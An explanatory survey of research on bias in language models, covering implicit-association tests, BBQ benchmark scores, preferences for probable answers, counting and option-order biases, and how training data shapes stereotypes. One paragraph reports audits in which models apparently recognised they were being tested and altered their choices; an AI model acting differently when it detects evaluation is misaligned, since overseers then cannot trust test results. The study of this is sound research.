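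Most of the models had passed direct tests of prejudice. A question such as "Are men better at leadership?", an example from the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), is easy to recognise, and chatbots often reject its premise. But the same models made stereotypical associations in the word-pairing task.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) repeated the comparison in English and Spanish with seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in both languages.

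"Implicit" means less here than it does for people, and applying the word to such a model does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding its real opinion. *Could you be wrong* (2025) explains that researchers use the label partly because the model has to supply the pairings and nothing else, so it has no chance to object or qualify its answer. The prompt does not offer "neither" as an option. Someone who knows the stereotype and rejects it might still write "Anna" after "caring" because the task requires a name and that one comes to mind.

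The forced choice can also exaggerate a small bias. If a model gives the stereotypical name a probability of 0.55 for every word, sampling from those probabilities produces an average score of 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, while always picking the likelier name produces a score of 1. A high score therefore shows that the association exists and is consistent in direction, but the probabilities are a better guide to its strength.

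Many recent models produce intermediate text before they answer, called inference-time reasoning, and this can change the result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word-pairing test with and without this reasoning, using the stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. Reasoning lowered the bias scores in some cases but not others. Rajwal and colleagues used a different test on five openly available models and found that step-by-step reasoning made some models less biased and others more biased.

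### Inkblots and imagined group differences

Most stereotypes in these tests are familiar, so a model could have learned them directly from its training text. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, wanted images with no established link to any group, so they chose four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art. Three hundred people each looked at four of the images and wrote down three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. For each of five social divisions, such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats, another 300 people predicted what members of the two groups would write.

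Two models that accept images, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks. For the direct task, the prompt assigned the model an identity, such as "You are a Republican". For each prediction task and image, the researchers ran the same prompt eighty times at four temperatures. They then had a model guess which group each set of words came from. If men's and women's words do not differ, the guesses should be right about half the time.

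For men and women, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the percentages of correct guesses were:

| Who supplied the words | Direct associations | Predictions about each group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 59.9 | 90.4 |

People's own associations barely depended on their gender, but their predictions did contain a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues call the human pattern exaggeration, because the predictions stayed fairly close to what people had actually written and amplified weak tendencies in it. The models' predictions separated the groups more sharply, and their content was related neither to the human associations nor to the models' own direct ones. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". The contrast was larger for politics, with 65.0 per cent for people's predictions and 90.4 per cent for GPT-4o mini's.

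Some of the gap may come from the design. Three hundred people are bound to vary more than one model that answers the same prompt eighty times, and repetitive answers are easier to sort. The results also depend on the judge. When Llama did the guessing, the percentages for predictions about men and women fell to 63.8 for people and 71.0 for GPT-4o mini, a difference of only seven points. The instructions also falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups, and the models may have taken this premise more literally than people did.

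Zhao and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from GPT-4o mini by showing it one person's answers for three images and having it predict that person's answers for a fourth. The predictions still varied less than people's real answers. But this follow-up covered only direct associations, where the model correctly showed little difference between groups. The evidence for invented stereotypes comes from the prediction task, in two small models that were well behind the leading ones by the time the paper appeared in July 2026.

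### Scores for the models of 2026

Developers mostly report social bias using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a collection of 58,492 questions first released in 2021. The questions come in pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reproduces an example in which a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". The clear version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names.

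Rajwal and colleagues give the formulas. For the clear questions, one counts the answers that name a person and the share of those that fit the stereotype:

$$s_{\text{clear}} = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{stereotypical}}}{n_{\text{named}}}\right) - 1$$

In a balanced set, the right answer fits the stereotype half the time, so a model that gets everything right scores zero. For the ambiguous questions, one multiplies the same expression by the share of wrong answers. Anthropic published these results in September 2026, in per cent:

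| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100 | 0.03 | 89.9 | −0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 0.02 | 82.1 | −2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6 | 0.55 | 72.4 | 1.77 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9 | 0.10 | 84.1 | −1.84 |

The ambiguous questions have become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. These models' bias scores are also low partly because the standard formula multiplies by the error rate, so a model that makes few errors scores low even if most of them match the stereotype. Sonnet 5 was wrong on 14 of every 1,000 ambiguous questions. If Anthropic used the standard formula, the model's score of 0.55 per cent means that about ten of those 14 errors matched the stereotype.

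The clear questions are more informative. Sonnet 5 got more than a quarter of them wrong even though the text contained the answer, and Mythos 5.1 missed about one in ten. Anthropic explains the negative scores as a slight tendency to answer "cannot be determined" more often when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. This tendency is tiny for Mythos 5.1. If all its errors were of this kind, it gave about 445 answers that confirmed a stereotype and 454 that contradicted one per 1,000 questions. Still, a model that won't say the nurse was the woman when the text says so has not done what was asked. It has either misread the text or disregarded it, and a test designed only to catch prejudice against a group could easily overlook this.

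BBQ covers a narrow part of what people use chatbots for. It always offers "unknown" as an answer, whereas a request for a story about a nurse usually requires the model to decide who the nurse is. A model could score zero for bias on BBQ and still make 96 of every 100 fictional nurses women. BBQ also names the groups in its questions, so it would not detect the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found through dialect. And because the questions have been public for five years, newer models may have been trained on them. Kotek and her co-authors wrote new sentences because of the same concern.

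Reading a model's reasoning does not fully make up for these gaps. Using BBQ, Rajwal and colleagues found that bias in the reasoning and bias in the final answer correlated at less than 0.6 in most cases. A model could reason without any visible stereotype and still give a stereotypical answer.

*HALF* (2025), an independent study, tests eight models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, on twelve datasets that resemble real applications, and weights the results by how much harm a biased output could do. Uses that could cause severe harm count three times as much as news summaries or general-purpose chatbots. The weights make explicit a judgment about which harms matter most, though someone who thinks that millions of slanted stories add up to serious harm would choose different weights.

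Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a writer who posts as cheema, discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, measurements inside the network linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. Anthropic gives little indication, cheema complains, of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits looked for misaligned behaviour in general and did not measure stereotypes, but the same problem may affect stereotype tests. A BBQ question about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club is much easier to recognise as a test than a hospital's request to rank forty applications for a nursing post.

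## Measuring preferences for frequent, typical and favourably placed answers

A model can also favour an answer because it is a common phrase, a round number or the first option in a list. These response biases are often more direct evidence about a model's grasp of meaning than stereotypes about groups of people are. A story about an unnamed nurse has no single correct pronoun, but an instruction to reverse a list of words has exactly one correct result. A model that follows the instruction should reach that result whether it is familiar or strange.

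### One right answer, more or less probable

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) published the best-known tests of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" means predicting the next word). They reasoned that a network trained mostly to predict Internet text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on deterministic tasks, where the input fixes the answer.

One of their tasks used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "nurse" becomes "ahefr". Every message is decoded the same way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded three sets of sentences. The most probable sentences came from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a less probable set, the researchers replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. For the third set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences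 to get strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The encoded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the sets differed mainly in how probable the answers were.

GPT-4's accuracy fell with the probability of the answer on this task and on four others:

| Task | Probable answer (% correct) | Improbable answer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
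| Reverse the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | 67 |

The comparison is harder to interpret for the swapping task because its inputs also differed in probability. The small gap in the last row comes from answers that were all real words, some common and some rare.

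In another set of sentences, the researchers changed a single word, and both models gave the familiar version more often than the correct one. When the bridge was now "of their owl", for example, GPT-4 decoded the phrase as "of their own".

Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a cause to the probability of its effects, shows why this might happen:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{message}) \propto P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

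The first factor on the right measures how well the encoded message fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how probable that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every candidate but one, so the second makes no difference. Suppose that a network has learned the cipher imperfectly. It gives the encoded word "bjy" a probability of 0.90 if the answer is "owl" and 0.02 if it is "own". After "building a bridge of their", it gives "own" a probability of 0.2 and "owl" 0.0001. The products are 0.004 for "own" and 0.00009 for "owl", so the wrong word comes out about 44 times as probable. These numbers are invented, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a network literally performs this calculation. But if their argument is right, a network should favour familiar text more strongly the worse it is at decoding the cipher. With a shift of ten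 places, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, some of its answers were well-known quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

A good proofreader would change "owl" to "own", and McCoy and colleagues accept that this habit is useful when the input contains a typing error. But here the instruction was to decode. An imperfect decoder would probably also turn some encoded sentences about a nurse and "his" shift into sentences about "her" shift. This error would have the same source as "own", a preference for probable text when the input is not decisive.

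In the tests, GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of one place and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. A person who can count back one place and three places can also count back two. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the common ones online, and GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on all the others. It sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32 per cent into reverse order. With numbers, where text often mentions both directions, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending.

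McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and claimed only that some cases are harder for a model than others. Their results do not show that GPT-4 was unable to do the harder cases.

### Models that reason before they answer

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in intermediate text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still fell from 92 per cent on messages with the most probable answers to 47 per cent on those with the least probable. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, it also tended to write more intermediate text when the answer was improbable.

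The effect of task rarity had nearly disappeared in o1, which scored about the same on the common and rare tasks in each of five pairs. This was partly because the tasks had become too easy. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might still favour probable answers when it reasons before answering. The model generates its reasoning by predicting text, so the reasoning may drift towards familiar words. It may also favour a line of reasoning because the conclusion looks plausible. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an example that fits the second explanation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, decoded a message correctly but repeatedly questioned the result because it "does not make sense in English".

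Later results confirm that reasoning largely removes the disadvantage on rare ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98.4 per cent of words in a test covering all 25 possible shifts. A model that could handle only the three common shifts would have scored at most 12 per cent. But all the answers were single words from the most probable group, so the test cannot show whether improbable answers were still harder.

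### Counting towards round numbers

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the items in lists of up to 100 letters or words. The models were more accurate when the right count was a number that appears often in Internet text. For instance, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. Large numbers are both rarer and harder to count to, so the researchers also compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours, and accuracy was still much higher for the common ones.

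In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count identical items in strings of increasing length. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated slips, and its accuracy then fell sharply. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the median capacity, although the typical model then wrote 224 times as much text.

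Beyond their limit, the models often gave round numbers regardless of the true count. The Bayesian argument predicts this, because once the input no longer points to a single answer, a model should give the more familiar number. People who lose count also guess round numbers, so these answers don't show that a model misunderstands "how many". A preference for round numbers doesn't explain all the errors, since Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100, with the last digit still correct.

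Older models tend to give particular numbers even on short lists. For *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models from 2024 and 2025 the same 1,300 lists of three to fifteen items. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was 40 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 or 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 or 15, and often gave an even number near the true one. Llama 3.1 70B almost always erred by counting too few. The models favoured different wrong numbers, so the frequency of numbers in ordinary text cannot fully explain the errors. All seven models counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common English words, perhaps because the strings are easier to tell apart.

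### The letter and the place of an option

Many tests of language models, including BBQ, are multiple choice. If a model favours option A, or whichever option comes first, its score partly measures that preference. Researchers can correct for this with a permutation test, in which they repeat each question with the options in a different order, leaving their meaning unchanged.

Suppose a test has fifty questions with two options each, such as whether a nurse (A) cares for patients or (B) repairs roofs. A model answers every question twice, once in each order, with these invented results:

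| Answers over the two orders | Questions |
|---|---|
| The correct option both times | 35 |
| The wrong option both times | 3 |
| Whatever stood under A both times | 10 |
| Whatever stood under B both times | 2 |

When the correct option is A, the model gets 35 + 10 = 45 questions right, or 90 per cent. When it is B, the model gets 35 + 2 = 37 right, or 74 per cent. Someone who ran the test in only one order could report either figure. The model's average accuracy across the two orders is 82 per cent, but it answers only 70 per cent of the questions correctly in both.

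In twelve questions, the model chose the same letter both times, so its actual answer changed. If it had no preference between A and B, each of these questions would be equally likely to go to either letter. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve letters, 79 (66 + 12 + 1) contain ten or more As, which is 1.9 per cent. Including results equally lopsided towards B raises the figure to 3.9 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the three questions that the model got wrong both times, it consistently chose the same content, so those mistakes may come from ignorance rather than a preference for a letter.

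This design cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first place in the list, because the first option is always labelled A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated them by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, and by removing the letters altogether. Preference for particular letters was a main cause of the bias. The models also preferred certain places in the list, but not consistently. In two versions of Llama 2, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on some tests and reduced it on another, perhaps because the two preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

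Much of this research looked only at the probabilities a model gave to the first token of its reply, such as "A" or "B". *Look at the Text* (2024) compares these probabilities with models' full written answers, and argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than the first-token results suggest. Results from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026 models. But repeating a test with the answer options in a different order only doubles the number of questions, so there is little reason to rely on a score from a single order.

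### Irrelevant words that colour the answer

When GPT-4o received the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", it continued with "eucalyptus leaves". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt affects the output through an association the prompt does not call for. In the title example, a man who likes yellow becomes a school bus driver. The literal sense of an idiom can also leak, so a prompt about a project that gets "the green light" may lead to output that mentions the colour green.

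A test for leakage compares two prompts that differ only in the suspect wording. If a model completes "His favorite food is" with pizza, but with eucalyptus when a sentence about koalas comes first, the koala sentence made the difference. One such pair shows that leakage can happen, but measuring how often it happens requires many pairs. The model's answers also need to be compared with people's. The request leaves the man's favourite food open, so a human writer might assume that the koala sentence was there for a reason and make a joke of it.

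Leakage is more clearly a fault when a task has one right answer. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of two, words from the instructions sometimes appeared in its answers. McCoy and colleagues report that it returned "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time" when the correct answer was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time". The model had used the instructions as if they were part of the message. A general preference for frequent text does not explain this error, because "decryption" is a much less common word than "decision".

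These examples come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they show that this type of error occurs but not how often current systems make it. A model that moves from "koalas" to "eucalyptus leaves" must have learned something true about koalas. It wrongly applies that association to a man who merely likes them, just as a model might apply an association between "nurse" and "she" to a nurse called Tom.

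### Believable conclusions

Logic problems are another way to separate what a text means from what readers expect. One example is the argument that all nurses are healthcare workers and some healthcare workers are men, so some nurses are men. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, since the men in healthcare could all be doctors. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form: all roses are plants, and some plants are trees, so some roses are trees. Psychologists have long known that people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.

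*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) gave people and models the same kinds of problem and varied the content while keeping the logical form the same. On simple inferences between sentences, both were accurate and content made little difference. On arguments like the one about nurses, both were less accurate and did significantly better when the content supported the logic. Both also showed a slight tendency to call arguments with nonsense words valid. On a harder task, the models were generally more accurate than people but showed larger content effects. Since people show these effects too, the effects alone do not prove that a model fails to understand "all" and "some".

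Reasoning before answering does not have a uniform effect on this bias. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested nested sentences that were equally complex but differed in plausibility. To illustrate, "the patient the nurse treated slept" is more plausible than "the nurse the patient treated slept", and only the order of the words shows who treated whom. On hard questions about sentences at the sixth level of complexity, Claude's accuracy with and without reasoning was:

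| Claude | Plausible sentences (%) | Implausible sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| With reasoning | 58.8 | 60.8 |

A gap of 2.4 points in favour of plausible sentences became a gap of 2 points in favour of implausible ones. On easy questions, reasoning helped Claude far more with implausible sentences (48.9 points) than with plausible ones (13.7 points). Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more on plausible sentences, so reasoning did not reduce their dependence on plausibility.

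A version of the problem persists in 2026. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about factual documents with questions about fictitious ones that have the same structure and require the same steps. Models were up to 15.7 per cent less accurate on the fictitious documents. Few of the wrong answers came from models giving a real-world answer they remembered instead of the one in the document, so familiar content seems to help the reasoning itself, in a way that the benchmark does not explain. The wording of a question can also mislead current models. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models often looked for a trick in plain questions phrased as riddles.

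### The usual number of legs

The same conflict arises when a model is given a picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which models count the legs of 91 familiar animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each pictured with one leg too many. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has reported the usual number instead of the one in the picture. The researchers produced each image at three sizes, 273 images in all, to check whether resolution made a difference.

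*CounterCount* (2026) extends this approach to other parts, such as ears and wheels, and marks the region of each image that contains the evidence. It traces the problem to the language models these systems are built on. Text constantly links dogs with four legs, and this knowledge can override what the image shows.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that the effect was still strong in two openly available models, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B. For many counts that conflicted with ordinary knowledge, the models gave the correct answer a probability close to zero, a more severe failure than mild uncertainty between "four" and "five". When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply on the altered images and hardly changed on ordinary ones. On questions about colour, it came close to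 one.

Examples of other pictures would not help a model that could not detect the extra leg, unless they merely taught it to distrust the usual answer. In that case, it might say "five" for every dog. This is less likely because accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The near-zero probabilities are therefore better evidence of which source of information the models use by default than of what they can extract from a picture. They also concern what Marconi calls referential competence, the ability to apply words to things. A model that says "four" here has misdescribed the animal in the picture, even if it could explain what "five" and "leg" mean.

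### The same metaphor from every model

Open-ended requests have no single right answer, but models can still lean towards a few typical ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots, collected fifty replies to each from 25 models, and compared the replies using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Although the sampling settings allowed for varied replies, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and success.

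These figures are hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that replies to unrelated requests have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* From the same data, they took pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them were above 0.8. Replies can therefore score as very similar just because they share a topic, a length and a style. The original pairs still passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the sameness was real.

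Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new replies from fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5 per cent of replies, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics and not representative of the rest. Across all twelve, the average similarity between replies from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier study, so the effect persisted in newer models.

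Neither study has a usable human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to check, but suspected that most of the "human" replies came from language models. Without reliable human answers, we can't tell whether the models exaggerate a human habit or repeat it about as often as people do. Either way, the metaphor is sensible and meets the request, so its frequency counts against the models' originality much more than against their grasp of the word "time".

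Instructions can also weaken the preference for common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that told a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to consider what most language models would say and do something else. Among the replies they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mainly spread replies more evenly over ideas that were already appearing.

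## Tracing a bias to the training data and the training method

If 96 per cent of the nurses in a chatbot's stories are women, the imbalance may come from the text the model learned from, from post-training, or from the setting used to pick each word. To find out which, researchers try to change one of these while keeping the others fixed.

### What people leave unsaid

In the Google Books collection, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers seldom mention that ripe bananas are yellow because readers already know it. Researchers call this habit reporting bias. Because of it, a collection of text can misrepresent the world before any model is trained on it.

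*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with 521 common objects. Crowdworkers rated how often each object has each of eleven colours. The researchers compared these ratings with counts of phrases such as "yellow banana" and with the predictions of language models. They expected the worst distortion for the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. In Google Books, 5.6 per cent of mentions of these objects included a colour word, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects such as shirts, which can be any colour.

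The models of 2021 were no better than the phrase counts at naming the typical colour of such objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models, which saw five worked examples first:

| Source of the answer | Typical colour correct, one-colour objects (%) |
|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google Books | 43.9 |
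| RoBERTa | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-3, largest version, five examples | 82.3 |
| PaLM, largest version, five examples | 80.8 |

The examples account for part of the gain, since GPT-3 scored 71.2 per cent without them and PaLM 53.0. Size also mattered, as larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people's ratings over all 521 objects and slightly less with the phrase counts. A model can therefore learn from text that bananas are yellow even though the most common phrase suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues could not say exactly how. Longer passages may state the typical colour, or the word "most" in the question may have steered the models away from exceptions.

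Making a model larger helps less when its training text barely contains the relevant information. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied image captions, which seldom mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the two billion captions in LAION describe a visible spatial relation such as "left of". Five sizes of OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, scored between 26 and 31 per cent on questions about such relations, where guessing would give 25.

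Kamath and colleagues tested whether habit was the cause by having people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, two captions in 100 said that something was absent. When the instructions asked for it, 52 did, which shows that people could write such captions but usually didn't. The researchers also trained an existing model further on data rich in counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7. The gain is small, but it is evidence that the lack of such text in the training data was part of the problem.

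Reporting bias could also distort counts of nurses. Someone who assumes that nurses are women has more reason to write "male nurse" than "female nurse". A count of adjectives might then suggest that most nurses are men, while a count of pronouns in the same text suggests that most are women.

### Why pretraining copies the lean

The average penalty in pretraining is known as cross-entropy. With *p* for the proportions in the text and *q* for the model's probabilities, it has two parts:

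$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part is how unpredictable the text itself is, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the text. Suppose that, in sentences about a nurse, the next word is "she" 87 per cent of the time and "he" otherwise. The average penalty then depends on the model's probability for "she" as follows:

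| Probability of "she" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 |

When the training data are skewed, training discourages a model from predicting an even split, but also from exaggerating the skew. The training formula doesn't distinguish a skew that comes from the meaning of "nurse" from one that comes from hiring patterns, which is Resnik's main complaint.

If this account is right, a model's stereotypes should follow the word pairings in its own training text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, checked this with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they measured how much more strongly the stereotyped words go together in the text, using pointwise mutual information:

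$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

If "nurse" occurs in one passage in 1,000 and "she" in one in ten, the two words would appear together by chance in one passage in 10,000. If they actually appear together in four in 10,000, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

Yahia and colleagues compared these figures with the preferences of two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, at many points in training. Before training, there was no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and consistently significant, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the stereotyping appeared in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills.

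### Removing documents

A correlation could still have some other cause, so removing text is a stronger test. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) did this with twenty years of *New York Times* articles. They used the embedding association test to measure how strongly an embedding linked men with science and women with the arts. They defined an article's contribution to the bias as the test score with the article in the collection minus the score without it.

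Brunet and colleagues used influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained system would change if one piece of its data were missing, because retraining the embedding once for every article would have taken far too long. To keep the calculation manageable, they let the embeddings of the affected words change and held the program's other numbers constant. They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. They used sets because the effect of a single article is smaller than the random variation between training runs. The estimated and actual changes agreed almost perfectly.

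The 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias made up less than 1 per cent of the collection. They were chosen using a different embedding program, but removing them lowered the score in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. Across the experiments, 34 of the 36 removals of randomly chosen articles had no significant effect. Removing the 10,000 articles did not significantly change word2vec's performance on analogies.

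The effects of most of the influential articles were easy to explain. Obituaries of male scientists raised the bias score, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about unequal pay for women in astronomy lowered it. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. An embedding can link two words because both appear near a third, so a search for sentences that contain both "nurse" and "she" would miss part of the source of the bias.

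The large drop partly reflects the test. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few articles can easily shift the embedding of a rare word. Removing 0.07 per cent of the articles could reverse the score, but that doesn't mean those articles accounted for all the embedding's associations between men and science. However, a second measure of bias also moved in the expected directions, so the effect was not confined to one formula.

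Researchers can remove a whole source from a language model's training data and train the model again. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. Leaving out the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests of stereotypes, but race scores rose on one test and fell on the other. Scores can also vary widely by chance. Among ten models trained on the same text from different random starting points, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 percentage points, although overall scores differed by only four. Yahia and colleagues trained only one model on each text, so some of the differences they found for particular kinds of stereotype may be due to chance.

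### Languages with less text

A model may also do worse at some tasks because it has seen less of the relevant text. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) studied this with the wug test in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. Psychologists designed the test to see whether children can apply grammatical rules to words they have never heard. A child who sees one "wug" and then two should say "wugs". Invented words also work for testing language models, because a model cannot have memorised their plurals.

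In one study, 160 people each formed the plurals of thirty invented words in their native language, which was English, Spanish, Greek or Catalan. Six models did the same task in all four languages. One older model, BERT, failed almost completely. The other five were about as accurate as people overall, but they did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four, while people did worst in English, at 84.8 per cent.

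Pantelidou and colleagues then compared two statistical explanations of the models' accuracy, one based on the number of speakers and the other on grammatical complexity. The number of speakers explained accuracy better, scoring 277.9 on the Akaike information criterion against 290.7 for complexity. The criterion rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and a lower score is better. For example, Spanish and Catalan grammars are about equally complex, but Spanish has some sixty times as many speakers, and four of the models got every Spanish word right.

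The researchers could not measure the amount of training text in each language, so they used the number of speakers as a stand-in. They note that Catalan has an unusually strong presence online for its size, which makes the stand-in less reliable for the language where the models did worst. Four languages are also very few for separating two explanations. Models did better in Spanish than in English, although English has more speakers, perhaps because invented words such as "sungus" led them to produce irregular plurals like "sungi". The result makes uneven coverage a plausible source of error but does not establish how much text a language needs.

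Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the models resemble competent speakers only superficially. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, since a person who had read little Catalan would probably also make more mistakes in it. Some people even wrote "computer" when the invented word was "fomputer", a kind of error that the models avoided.

### Errors that clean text does not prevent

Suppose a developer could remove every falsehood from the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a well-trained base model should still produce some. They compared writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In that task, half the statements come from the text and half are random errors, and the model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a high enough probability. A model that is bad at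 judging must also make errors when writing:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| is the number of possible errors. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements to which it assigns high probability with how often those statements occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

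A model has no way to judge statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthday of a nurse whom the training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues used an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how common such cases are. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose a text has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. About one in five further statements from the same source would then concern someone new, and a guess at that person's birthday would be right once in 365 times.

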